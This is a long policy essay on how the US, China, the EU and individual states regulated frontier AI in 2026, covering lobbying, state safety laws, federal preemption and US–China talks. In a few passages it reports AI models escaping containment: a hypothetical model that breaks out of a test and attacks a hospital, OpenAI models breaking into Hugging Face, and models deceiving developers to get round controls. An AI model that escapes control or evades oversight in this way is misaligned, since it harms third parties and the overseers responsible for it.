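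Rules can also protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. Anthropic or Google can afford a department of lawyers and safety testers, but a new company may not. According to 高's (2026) report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have warned that early restrictions on open models would leave the market to a few closed developers. The three companies have an interest in saying so, but economists have documented the same pattern in other industries.

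Regulation can also harm people by delaying useful models. If a model could help researchers find a treatment a year sooner, a year's delay would lead to deaths that the treatment could have prevented, and the victims would never learn that regulation had affected them. The economist Sam Peltzman made a similar argument about medicines in 1973. He found that stricter American approval rules, passed in 1962, had greatly reduced the number of new drugs without clearly improving their quality. People are more likely to blame officials for approving a dangerous product than for delaying a useful one.

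This is a good case against licensing every model or writing detailed rules for uses that nobody yet understands, but it assumes that society can correct its mistakes later. That is true of a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, which the company can fix. But nobody can recall a published model that helps people build a biological weapon, so waiting for proof of harm may mean waiting too long. Early regulation also risks mistakes that are slow to reverse, and whether that risk is worse than the risk of waiting depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is.

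Ignorance about the risks is also a poor argument against making developers report what they know. Reports on large training runs and safety tests would give officials the evidence that opponents of early regulation want them to wait for, and would cost little compared with training a frontier model. Biden's order required such reports. A government worried mainly about regulating before it understood the risks would have had good reason to keep that requirement.

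The worry about incumbents also applies to light regulation. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House previewed its voluntary framework mostly to large companies and left out most open-source developers. Semafor noted that companies outside the briefing might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. Published rules would at least let a small company see what it had to do.

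### Lobbying, expertise and investment

Lobbying is another possible reason for governments' reluctance, besides rivalry between countries, and it clearly affected the June order. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Trump put off the May signing after calls from Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, and other technology leaders. NOTUS adds that Sacks was concerned about the effect on the industry. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, some in the industry wanted 14, and the signed order allowed 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the change as "the AI industry's latest victory".

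Lobbying seems to have made a voluntary review shorter. This was a fairly small victory, since developers could have refused a 90-day review too. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed text as nearly identical to a draft that leaked in May. There is less evidence that lobbying stopped the administration from imposing a mandatory review.

The companies also want different things. 高 reports that Anthropic favours mandatory testing and would let the government stop high-risk models from being deployed. OpenAI wants Congress to set national safety standards. Google prefers voluntary audits, checked by an independent body under federal supervision. If Congress simply did what the leading developers asked, it would probably have passed a law by now.

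Lobbying and rivalry are also hard to separate as causes, because lobbyists use rivalry as an argument. When the White House asked for ideas for its Action Plan in 2025, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", as Abiri notes. An official who votes against a rule may be motivated by loyalty to a donor, worry about China, or both.

Lack of expertise explains some of the delay in Europe, where the standards were late, and perhaps some of the confusion in Washington. The White House has reportedly put no single department or official in charge of AI regulation, and the national cyber director, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary share the work. But expertise doesn't ensure that a government will write good rules, even if it may be necessary for them. Britain has one of the strongest government AI testing teams in the world and still has no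 bill.

Dependence on investment fits the British case better. Britain hosts much of Google DeepMind but has no other company near the frontier, and its government has sought American money for data centres. In September 2025 American technology companies announced about £31 billion of investment in the country. A minister may reasonably fear that strict rules would send the next data centre to France. Britain is competing with friendly countries for this investment, so a deal between Washington and Beijing wouldn't end the rivalry.

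If fear of China is the main reason Washington has been slow to regulate AI developers, an agreement with China should make it more willing to do so, but such an agreement would change less if lobbying or investment matters more. Rivalry with China probably matters most in the United States, where the president gave it as a reason for cancelling the May signing, and less in Britain.

### Are governments really reluctant?

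The American shift in mid-2026 is the best evidence against a strong version of the claim that governments are reluctant to bind AI developers. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describes the June order as the administration's most significant step towards federal oversight of AI. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, considers the order voluntary in form but stresses the institutions it builds. It also calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment, which slightly overstates its novelty, since CAISI had signed its agreements with three companies a month earlier.

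Others think the order is too weak to matter. According to the law firm King & Spalding, Senator Bernie Sanders objected that it is voluntary and "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Judging by the order's text, his objection has some merit.

The programme is nominally voluntary, but companies may find it hard to refuse. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that the White House is running a system of "soft compliance", in which a company has no real room to refuse once officials decide that its model threatens national security. Anthropic and OpenAI had both experienced this in June, when officials restricted Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6.

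These interventions are evidence against the idea that fear of China paralyses Washington, because officials held back some of the best American models for weeks while Chinese developers carried on. But the administration has avoided a standing rule that sets out in advance what every developer must do. Five Democratic senators complained about this in the summer and asked for clear, public rules in place of shifting instructions from the White House.

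A narrower version of the thesis still holds. Governments will interfere with their own developers when they see an immediate danger, but they are reluctant to commit to general rules that would apply even when a rival is close. Case-by-case power is better than none, and officials can use it faster than a legislature can act. But they can also stop using it without telling anyone, and companies that haven't alarmed them can carry on as before.

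The EU places real duties on frontier models, but they fall mostly on American companies, so Europe gives up less of its own position by imposing them. A law that clearly slows a country's own leading developers is stronger evidence that governments will bind developers in a race. China's registration system comes close, because it burdens Chinese companies with checks that their American rivals don't face at home. Beijing accepts this disadvantage to control political content, which suggests that a government will bind its own developers if it cares enough about the harm. Beijing has not yet shown the same concern about what people can do with published model weights.

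Two developments would weaken even the narrower thesis. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to turn the September accord into binding regulation. If it did so without waiting for China to adopt similar rules, fear of falling behind would look much less decisive. The same would be true if China required Moonshot and Z.ai to test for dangerous abilities before publishing weights. But if a Chinese model caught up with American models and American officials responded by shortening or waiving their review, that would be strong evidence that rivalry sets the limit.

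## What happens when AI rules differ from place to place?

A developer in San Francisco that sells a model in New York and Paris has to follow the laws of California, New York and the European Union, and nobody designed those laws to fit together. The developer could build a version for each place, follow the strictest rule everywhere, move its work somewhere more lenient, or stop selling where the rules are strictest.

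Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat this as a game between governments and companies. A government decides whether to regulate. If it does, each company either complies or tries to evade the rule. If companies evade it, the government must then step up enforcement or tolerate the evasion. A company can also leave the market, as Google did in China when it refused to comply with censorship.

Suppose a developer can follow a European rule only in Europe, for €50 million a year, or worldwide, for €100 million a year. If it follows the rule only in Europe, it also has to maintain a separate version of its product.

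- If the separate version costs €80 million, following the rule only in Europe costs €130 million in total. The developer does better to follow it everywhere.
- If the separate version costs €20 million, the total is €70 million. The developer follows the rule in Europe and ignores it elsewhere.
- If the developer earns less in Europe than the cheaper of these options costs, it leaves.

### Does Europe's law spread?

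The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the first result the Brussels effect. It needs a market too valuable to leave, a regulator able to enforce a strict rule, customers who can't move away, and a product that is expensive to split into versions. Apple, for example, switched to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them.

The cost of making separate versions of an AI model for different places depends on the rule. A developer won't train a frontier model twice, so rules about training data, safety tests or the security of the weights should spread fairly easily. Rules about labels or content filters should stay local, because a company can turn on a label or filter for just one country.

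There is some evidence of this pattern. OpenAI uses one governance framework to meet both Californian and European rules on frontier models. In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026) expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as global companies did with the EU's data protection law.

But similar practices don't prove that Europe exported its rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, argues that American and European rules developed together. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI came before the AI Act, and the same companies, researchers and campaign groups worked on both sides of the Atlantic. Yoshua Bengio, for instance, backed a Californian bill and then helped to write the European code of practice. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*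 says that much of California's law codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow. If a company was going to write a safety framework anyway, European rules haven't changed its behaviour much.

Governments outside the EU have copied its AI Act only in part. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, places extra duties on high-impact uses, much as the EU does, and Brazil's Senate passed a bill with a similar structure in December 2024. Japan instead passed a law in 2025 that promotes AI and contains no fines. Canada's AI bill lapsed in January 2025.

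### Products that Europe didn't get

Lancieri and colleagues report that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. These cases are weaker evidence about the AI Act than they appear, because Apple blamed the EU's competition rules for digital platforms and Meta's dispute was mainly about privacy law and training data. Apple held back its AI features in 2024 and brought them to European iPhones the following spring. Meta's licence for Llama 4 did not allow companies based in the EU to use the model directly, but Meta had published the weights, so the licence was the only barrier.

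European digital law as a whole can delay a product, and the AI Act may add to the uncertainty. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still sell their main models in Europe, which suggests that the duties on frontier models cost them less than the market is worth.

American rules can also keep AI out of Europe. In June 2026, US export controls blocked people who weren't US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to CSIS. European customers therefore lost access to two of the best models in the world.

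### Can developers escape by moving?

Regulatory arbitrage means moving or structuring an activity so that more lenient rules apply. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* compares it to merchants docking a few miles along the coast to avoid a king's tax. It is worthwhile when the rule depends on where the work happens and moving costs less than complying.

Developers can't easily escape frontier AI laws by moving elsewhere. The EU's duties apply to models on sale in Europe, wherever the developer trained them. California's law also applies beyond the state's borders, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). New York's covers only models that someone develops or operates at least partly in New York, but avoiding it would mean giving up many customers. There is little sign that any leading developer has moved its training to avoid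 a safety law. Access to electricity and chips probably matters far more than these laws when developers decide where to put a data centre.

Restructuring AI work is easier than moving it to another jurisdiction. A developer could keep a training run just below a legal threshold, or restrict a powerful model to its own staff so that the European duties mostly don't apply. California partly addresses the second possibility by requiring developers to send the state an assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.

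A race to the bottom happens when governments weaken their rules to attract or keep companies. A government has reason to do this only if the companies can credibly threaten to leave and the government values their presence more than the protection it gives up. The bargain is more tempting when most of the harm falls on other places.

The evidence is mixed, but so far AI rules seem to be moving towards the middle. Europe delayed its rules on high-risk uses partly because of worries about competitiveness. California's SB 1047, the strictest American bill, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 after heavy opposition from the industry. CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills have failed while more modest ones have become law. But states that had no frontier law have since adopted one, and Illinois went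 further than California.

### Paying twice, or falling through

Companies have to duplicate work when they can't satisfy every rule by meeting the strictest one. A developer can meet both a 15-day and a 72-hour deadline by always reporting within 72 hours. But there is no strictest version to follow when two places define an incident differently, use different forms and have officials who ask different questions.

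The technology trade association CCIA found that nearly every state with a legislative session in 2026 had introduced AI bills, and it warns that differing definitions and duties raise costs (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*). Its members would pay those costs, so it has a reason to stress them. Counts of introduced bills also exaggerate the problem because most are not enacted. Dunne reports that state legislatures introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, or about one in eight.

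Most of those laws aren't about frontier models. *AI Policy Contagion*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, describes several distinct patchworks of laws, including one on algorithmic pricing. These differences may be a real problem for a small company that sells hiring software in thirty states, but a frontier developer with billions in revenue can afford to file a few extra reports.

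Gaps, where a model falls outside every rule, may be the more serious problem for safety. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 falls below both the EU's compute threshold and California's, which is ten times as high at 10²⁶ operations. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that California's law would also miss DeepSeek's latest models, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar American ones. According to CSIS, only three of the models whose compute Epoch AI had estimated by May 2026 exceeded California's threshold, and about fifteen more fell between the two.

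Unlike the European Commission, California's officials can't extend the rules to a model below the threshold. Starting in 2027, the state's technology department must report each year on whether the threshold still makes sense, but the legislature would have to make any change.

### Three states with nearly the same law

California, New York and Illinois have the only frontier AI laws in the United States. Their sponsors coordinated, and the results are similar.

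| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Required |
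| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Power to shut down a model | None | None | None |

The main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above the 10²⁶ threshold. Such a company must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must then follow that framework. The laws don't set a maximum level of risk, so a company that published a weak framework and followed it might be complying.

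New York's AI law shows how one state's rule can spread to another. The legislature had passed a tougher bill, but Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on changes that followed California's text. IAPP's *The new frontier*, from an association of privacy professionals, calls this a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect". New York still set a shorter deadline for incident reports than California did. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul had proposed California's 15 days, but legislators got the deadline back down to 72 hours.

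Illinois added a requirement that an independent auditor check whether a developer is following its own safety policies. This gives the public some protection against a company that publishes good rules and ignores them. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that the Illinois bill passed almost unanimously, with Republican support.

Some free-market analysts also like the basic approach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

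### One incident, three sets of officials

Serious incidents have already happened. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and even the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed failures to contain AI agents in the summer of 2026.

Suppose that at noon on Monday 1 February 2027, a month after New York's law takes effect, a large developer discovers that one of its models has broken out of a test and attacked a hospital's computers. The hospital has cancelled operations, and a patient has been injured. The attack is over, so nobody else is in immediate danger. The developer sells the model in California, New York and the EU.

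| Place | Who must hear of it | How soon | Latest date here | Who could order the model's withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | 16 February | Nobody, under this law |
| New York | New AI office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 4 February, noon | Nobody, under this law |
| EU | The Commission's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, or 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 6 or 3 February | The European Commission, but only within the EU |

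Both state laws let the attorney general sue for penalties, which in New York are up to $1 million for a first violation, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. A prosecutor might also persuade a court to order a halt under another law, but that would take time.

Developers and regulators could disagree about when New York's 72 hours start. *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, a guide by the law firm Fisher Phillips, counts from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, while Route Fifty says that a reasonable belief is enough. The difference could matter a good deal, because investigators may need a week to establish what a model did. The European deadlines come from the voluntary code of practice. The AI Act itself says only that developers must report "without undue delay", so a company that hasn't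 signed the code has more room to argue about timing.

If the patient had escaped injury, California might not have received a report, though the European code would still treat the attack as a cybersecurity breach. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, may therefore have fallen outside California's duty to report.

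No federal AI law requires the developer to tell the federal government, even though it is the American authority most able to restrict the model quickly, as it did with Mythos and Fable. A federal reporting rule could fix this without adding a fourth report. New York's law lets its AI office accept compliance with a suitable federal rule in place of the state's, even if the federal rule doesn't require a report to New York.

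### Colorado and the limits of an executive order

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. In the spring of 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a large budget bill, and that July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican leaders tried again in November. That attempt also failed.

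President Trump then used his existing powers. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also asked the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws and threatened to withhold some federal grants from states that had them. California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

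An executive order directs federal officials but can't repeal a state law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has opposed every federal attempt at preemption since that order and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws. The group is right about the president, but agencies can sometimes override state law, though only with power that Congress has given them. Congress has not clearly given any agency that power over AI development.

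The order cited Colorado's AI law as an example of the problem, saying it might force models to produce false results. The law, passed in 2024, aimed to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. *AI state legislation*, an anonymous online tracker, records that a federal magistrate judge blocked the law in April 2026, two months before it was due to take effect, and that the court let the Justice Department join the case. In a story that ABC News carried in June, the Associated Press said there was no indication that the White House had gone to court against a state AI law. The two accounts may both be right if the government joined someone else's lawsuit, but the tracker is weak evidence.

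Dunne credits the order with rolling back or narrowing laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas. This seems plausible for Colorado, but Texas had already cut down its main AI bill before passing it in mid-2025, so the order can't explain that change. The order also didn't stop Illinois from passing its frontier law. The Colorado case is fairly weak evidence about whether the frontier laws would survive in court, because a duty to prevent discrimination raises different legal questions from a duty to publish a safety plan.

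### The bills in Congress

Only Congress can settle the matter, and members of both chambers tried in 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that for three years the draft would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws about their use.

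The draft would also put much of what the three states require into federal law. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, and they would face fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking the safety rules. Dunne says that independent organisations, licensed by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would audit them. State attorneys general could enforce the federal standards, according to Trahan's office.

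*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September. The plan is much stronger than any of the three state laws. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of an unsafe model, subject to a challenge in court. The three leading developers are all American, so this power would apply to all of them. The plan would also override state AI laws.

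The senators hadn't published a text, and they disagreed about who should test the models. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported disputes over how far the bill should go. The talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed part of the difficulty to Trump's opposition to regulation.

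Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and will take control in January 2027. Congress had passed neither plan by early December, and any bill still pending when the new Congress begins will lapse. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) notes that many new members want strict rules but that a bill would have to survive Trump's veto. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork to survive the election, though they think a federal standard is possible.

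### Should one law replace the states'?

Supporters of federal preemption, which would override state AI laws, have a good argument about democracy. Adam Thierer told Congress in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* that lawmakers in Sacramento and Albany shouldn't dictate AI policy for the whole country. If developers follow California's rules everywhere, people in Ohio live under rules they had no vote on. A catastrophe could also cross state lines, and the federal government has classified intelligence and export powers that no state has.

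This argument is hard to reconcile with the complaint about fifty conflicting rules. If every developer ends up following California, each needs only one compliance system. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI*, argues that the United States learned from earlier digital technologies that a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. That is a fair criticism of state AI law in general, but a weaker one of three frontier laws that share most of their text.

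Opponents point out that Congress might remove the states' protections and then fail to update its own. Brad Carson of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation says that the House draft would turn the current minimum into "a federal ceiling". Three years is a long time in this field. If Congress had frozen state law at the end of 2025, Illinois couldn't have added its audit requirement, which the House draft has since borrowed. CSIS similarly says that states are useful test beds whose experience should inform a federal law.

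A lot depends on what Congress would replace the state laws with. The 2025 moratorium would have removed protections and offered nothing in return, and the 99 senators had good reason to reject it. The House draft would apply most of the states' frontier rules nationally, so opponents would lose less if it passed, and its ban would expire. The Senate plan might be worth the loss of the state laws if the final text gave officials the power to block a release, but nobody can judge that without a text.

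### Four possible outcomes for the world

Lancieri and colleagues extend their game from one country to many and describe four possible results.

| Outcome | When it happens | Evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Complying with each country's rules is fairly cheap, and governments tolerate some evasion | Developers sell much the same models in America and Europe under different laws |
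| International harmonisation | Differences cost so much that governments and companies want common rules | Safety frameworks look alike, but no treaty requires them |
| Unilateral imposition | One market is too valuable to leave, and separate versions cost too much | Some developers use one compliance system, but few countries have copied the AI Act in full |
| Global fragmentation | Governments accept high costs to keep AI under national control | China screens AI services before launch, and America restricts exports of chips and sometimes models |

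In mid-2025, they thought harmonisation and a Brussels effect were unlikely in the short to medium term. They expected "strategic fragmentation", in which governments insist on independence over things like compute and training data but cooperate where they clearly benefit.

That forecast has held up fairly well. America and Europe seem closest to the outcome of multiple local regimes, though their rules are more alike than one would expect from governments that criticise each other's approach so often. Lancieri and colleagues also saw Washington's deregulation as a push towards what business wanted, and could not have known that three large states would move the other way.

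The divide between America and China is closer to global fragmentation. China's registration rules and American export controls both keep products from crossing between the two countries. The separation is far from complete, though, because American companies host Chinese open-weight models and anyone can download them. An American regulator could order those companies to stop, but it couldn't make Moonshot, a Chinese developer, test its next model before releasing it.

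## Why has international coordination not closed the gap, and what could?

An agreement between the United States and China could give each government some say over the other's AI developers. Since 2023, governments have discussed AI at four global summits, in the G7, at the United Nations and, in 2026, at three meetings between Presidents Trump and Xi. None of these talks has created a legal duty for any developer to test, delay or stop a frontier model.

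### What each attempt requires

| Attempt | Who takes part | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Nothing binding |
| Seoul summit, 2024 | Governments and 16 companies | Nothing binding, though the companies promised to set their own risk thresholds |
| Paris summit, 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or UK | Nothing binding |
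| New Delhi summit, 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | Nothing binding |
| G7 Hiroshima process, 2023 | Seven rich democracies, and companies that choose to report | A voluntary code of conduct |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Countries that ratify it | Legal duties on human rights and AI, with wide exemptions |
| UN scientific panel, 2025 | 40 experts | Reports on the evidence |
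| UN Global Dialogue, 2026 | All UN members | A yearly meeting |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | 29 countries, including China and Russia | Cooperation towards general aims, such as safe and fair AI |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | The US and China | Talks, but no stated duty to report an incident |

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States and China both signed its declaration, acknowledging that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul six months later, governments said they would work on shared thresholds for severe risks before the next summit. They still had none when they met in Paris in February 2025, where the United States and Britain declined to sign even a general statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States signed the New Delhi declaration a year later, but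 it is mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, and its projects are voluntary.

The G7's code of conduct asks developers to test their models, report incidents and protect weights from theft. Developers can send the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, a report on how they follow the code. The OECD publishes these reports but doesn't audit them.

The Council of Europe's convention would legally bind the countries that ratify it. Their own use of AI must respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they have more freedom in how they deal with private companies. The convention doesn't cover national defence, and it largely exempts research on systems that aren't yet in use. President Biden's government signed it, but the United States isn't obliged to carry it out without ratifying it. China hasn't signed it.

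The UN's scientific panel reviews evidence and leaves the rules to governments. The United States was one of only two countries to vote against appointing its 40 members. The members wrote their first report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports that they warned that safeguards were failing to keep pace with AI's abilities.

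More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended the first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. According to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on the international law blog EJIL:Talk!, they said very little about which forum should stop AI from becoming a risk to peace or security. They came closest to agreement on giving every country access to AI.

China has meanwhile created its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. It will be based in Shanghai, and its founders include Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that no major Western democracy joined.

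### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Direct talks between the United States and China matter more than any of these, because the two governments have jurisdiction over all the companies near the frontier. Their officials first met about AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing on it, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

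The September talks went further. Roytburg reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. That same week, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. By the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the governments had agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

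The agreement on AI takes up three sentences of the official Chinese list, which also covers tariffs and is reproduced in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House wording in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) is almost the same. Neither text defines an incident, names the officials who will run the channel or sets a deadline for reporting. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model, Beijing could use the channel to warn Washington, but the agreement would not require it to.

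The channel still has some value. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) thought the summit's small steps were worth having, partly because regular contact between officials can stop a problem from escalating. Improving a channel with vague rules is also easier than creating a new one.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The promise appeared in no written statement, and neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Even if both sides keep the promise, it limits only military use of AI and leaves companies free to train and release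 what they like.

Trump also said the two countries had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. At the same meeting, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Three days earlier, his Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips.

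### Why the leading powers hold back

The countries whose agreement matters most have the strongest reasons to avoid binding limits. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through a treaty when it can regulate the companies at home if it chooses. A treaty would also give it some control over Chinese developers. That control matters because Chinese models are only a little behind in dangerous skills, though American officials may not value it highly while those models are behind.

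The same rule can also affect countries differently. Suppose American developers are six months ahead. If both countries stop training on the same day, the American lead becomes permanent. If they instead agree on a ceiling that no model may pass, Chinese developers reach it six months after the Americans and the lead disappears. Washington should therefore prefer a freeze and Beijing a ceiling, so the two governments could fail to agree on how to slow down even if both want to.

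### The verification problem

A government that signs a treaty needs to know whether the other side is keeping it. Chatham House says China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. This applies less to weights, since Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek publish theirs, but Chinese developers keep their training methods and unreleased models secret. Anthropic would probably not welcome Chinese inspectors either.

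Limits on AI are harder to verify than limits on missiles. Inspectors can count missiles without learning how to build one. But a data centre training a forbidden model can look much like one answering customers' questions, so inspectors may need to see the code, the data or the model itself to tell the difference with confidence. These are the developer's most valuable secrets, and they are easy to steal. The weights of a frontier model can fit on a drive the size of a pack of cards, and an engineer can explain a new training method in a conversation.

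Unless the two governments can verify each other's compliance, each has to allow for the possibility that the other is cheating. That can be enough to keep both racing even in an assurance game, where each would slow down if it could see the other doing the same.

### Many members, weak rules

Negotiators can usually get strict rules or wide membership, but seldom both. Cihon and colleagues cite the Paris Agreement on climate change. The US Senate was unlikely to ratify a treaty with firm obligations, so negotiators settled on pledges and reviews that a president could accept without Senate approval. They weakened the agreement for every country to secure American membership, but the United States later withdrew.

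The UN works by consensus on AI, which gives reluctant governments a lot of influence. At the Geneva dialogue, the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to respect international human rights law, while the statement from the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, didn't mention human rights, according to EJIL:Talk!. Pakistan told the Security Council in September that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology. This worry is reasonable for a country without frontier developers, but it makes a strict global rule less likely.

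Agreements among many countries also take time. Cihon and colleagues note that in 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a 38% cut. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. If an AI treaty took eleven years, the models it was written to regulate would probably no longer be in use.

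Finally, somebody has to enforce the rules. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions, but the United States and China can each veto sanctions against themselves. Chatham House adds that UN bodies lack the speed and technical skill to keep up with AI, and that American withdrawals from international organisations have weakened the whole system.

### Will it take a crisis?

Chatham House concludes that durable governance may emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse than coordinating. Two earlier agreements offer some support for this. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline. Governments adopted a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986.

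But a crisis doesn't guarantee cooperation. After the Covid-19 pandemic began, governments took more than five years to adopt a pandemic agreement, and by then the United States had announced that it was leaving the World Health Organization. An AI disaster that one country blamed on another could easily make agreement harder.

The events of 2026 suggest that smaller shocks can lead to some coordination. Washington and Beijing agreed on their incident channel a few months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and after Chatham House had published its analysis. The break-in probably contributed to the agreement, though it may not have caused it on its own. A larger crisis would probably produce more ambitious rules, but officials would have little time to design them and would tend to use whatever plan was ready.

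### One central body or many?

Some people want a single international agency for AI. Cihon and colleagues looked at the record of earlier institutions and found good arguments for and against creating one.

A central body can prevent rules from contradicting each other. To protect the ozone layer, the 1987 Montreal Protocol encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-depleting substances with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Environmental treaties have no common authority that could have settled the conflict between ozone and climate goals, and governments took decades to amend the protocol. AI could produce a similar conflict if one organisation spreads open-weight models to poorer countries while another tries to keep hacking tools from spreading.

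A central body can also become very powerful. The World Trade Organization (WTO) made equal treatment of its members a basic rule of world trade, and environmental negotiators have avoided trade measures for fear of conflict with it. Taking part in a central body also costs less, because a small country or campaign group can send people to one forum instead of a dozen.

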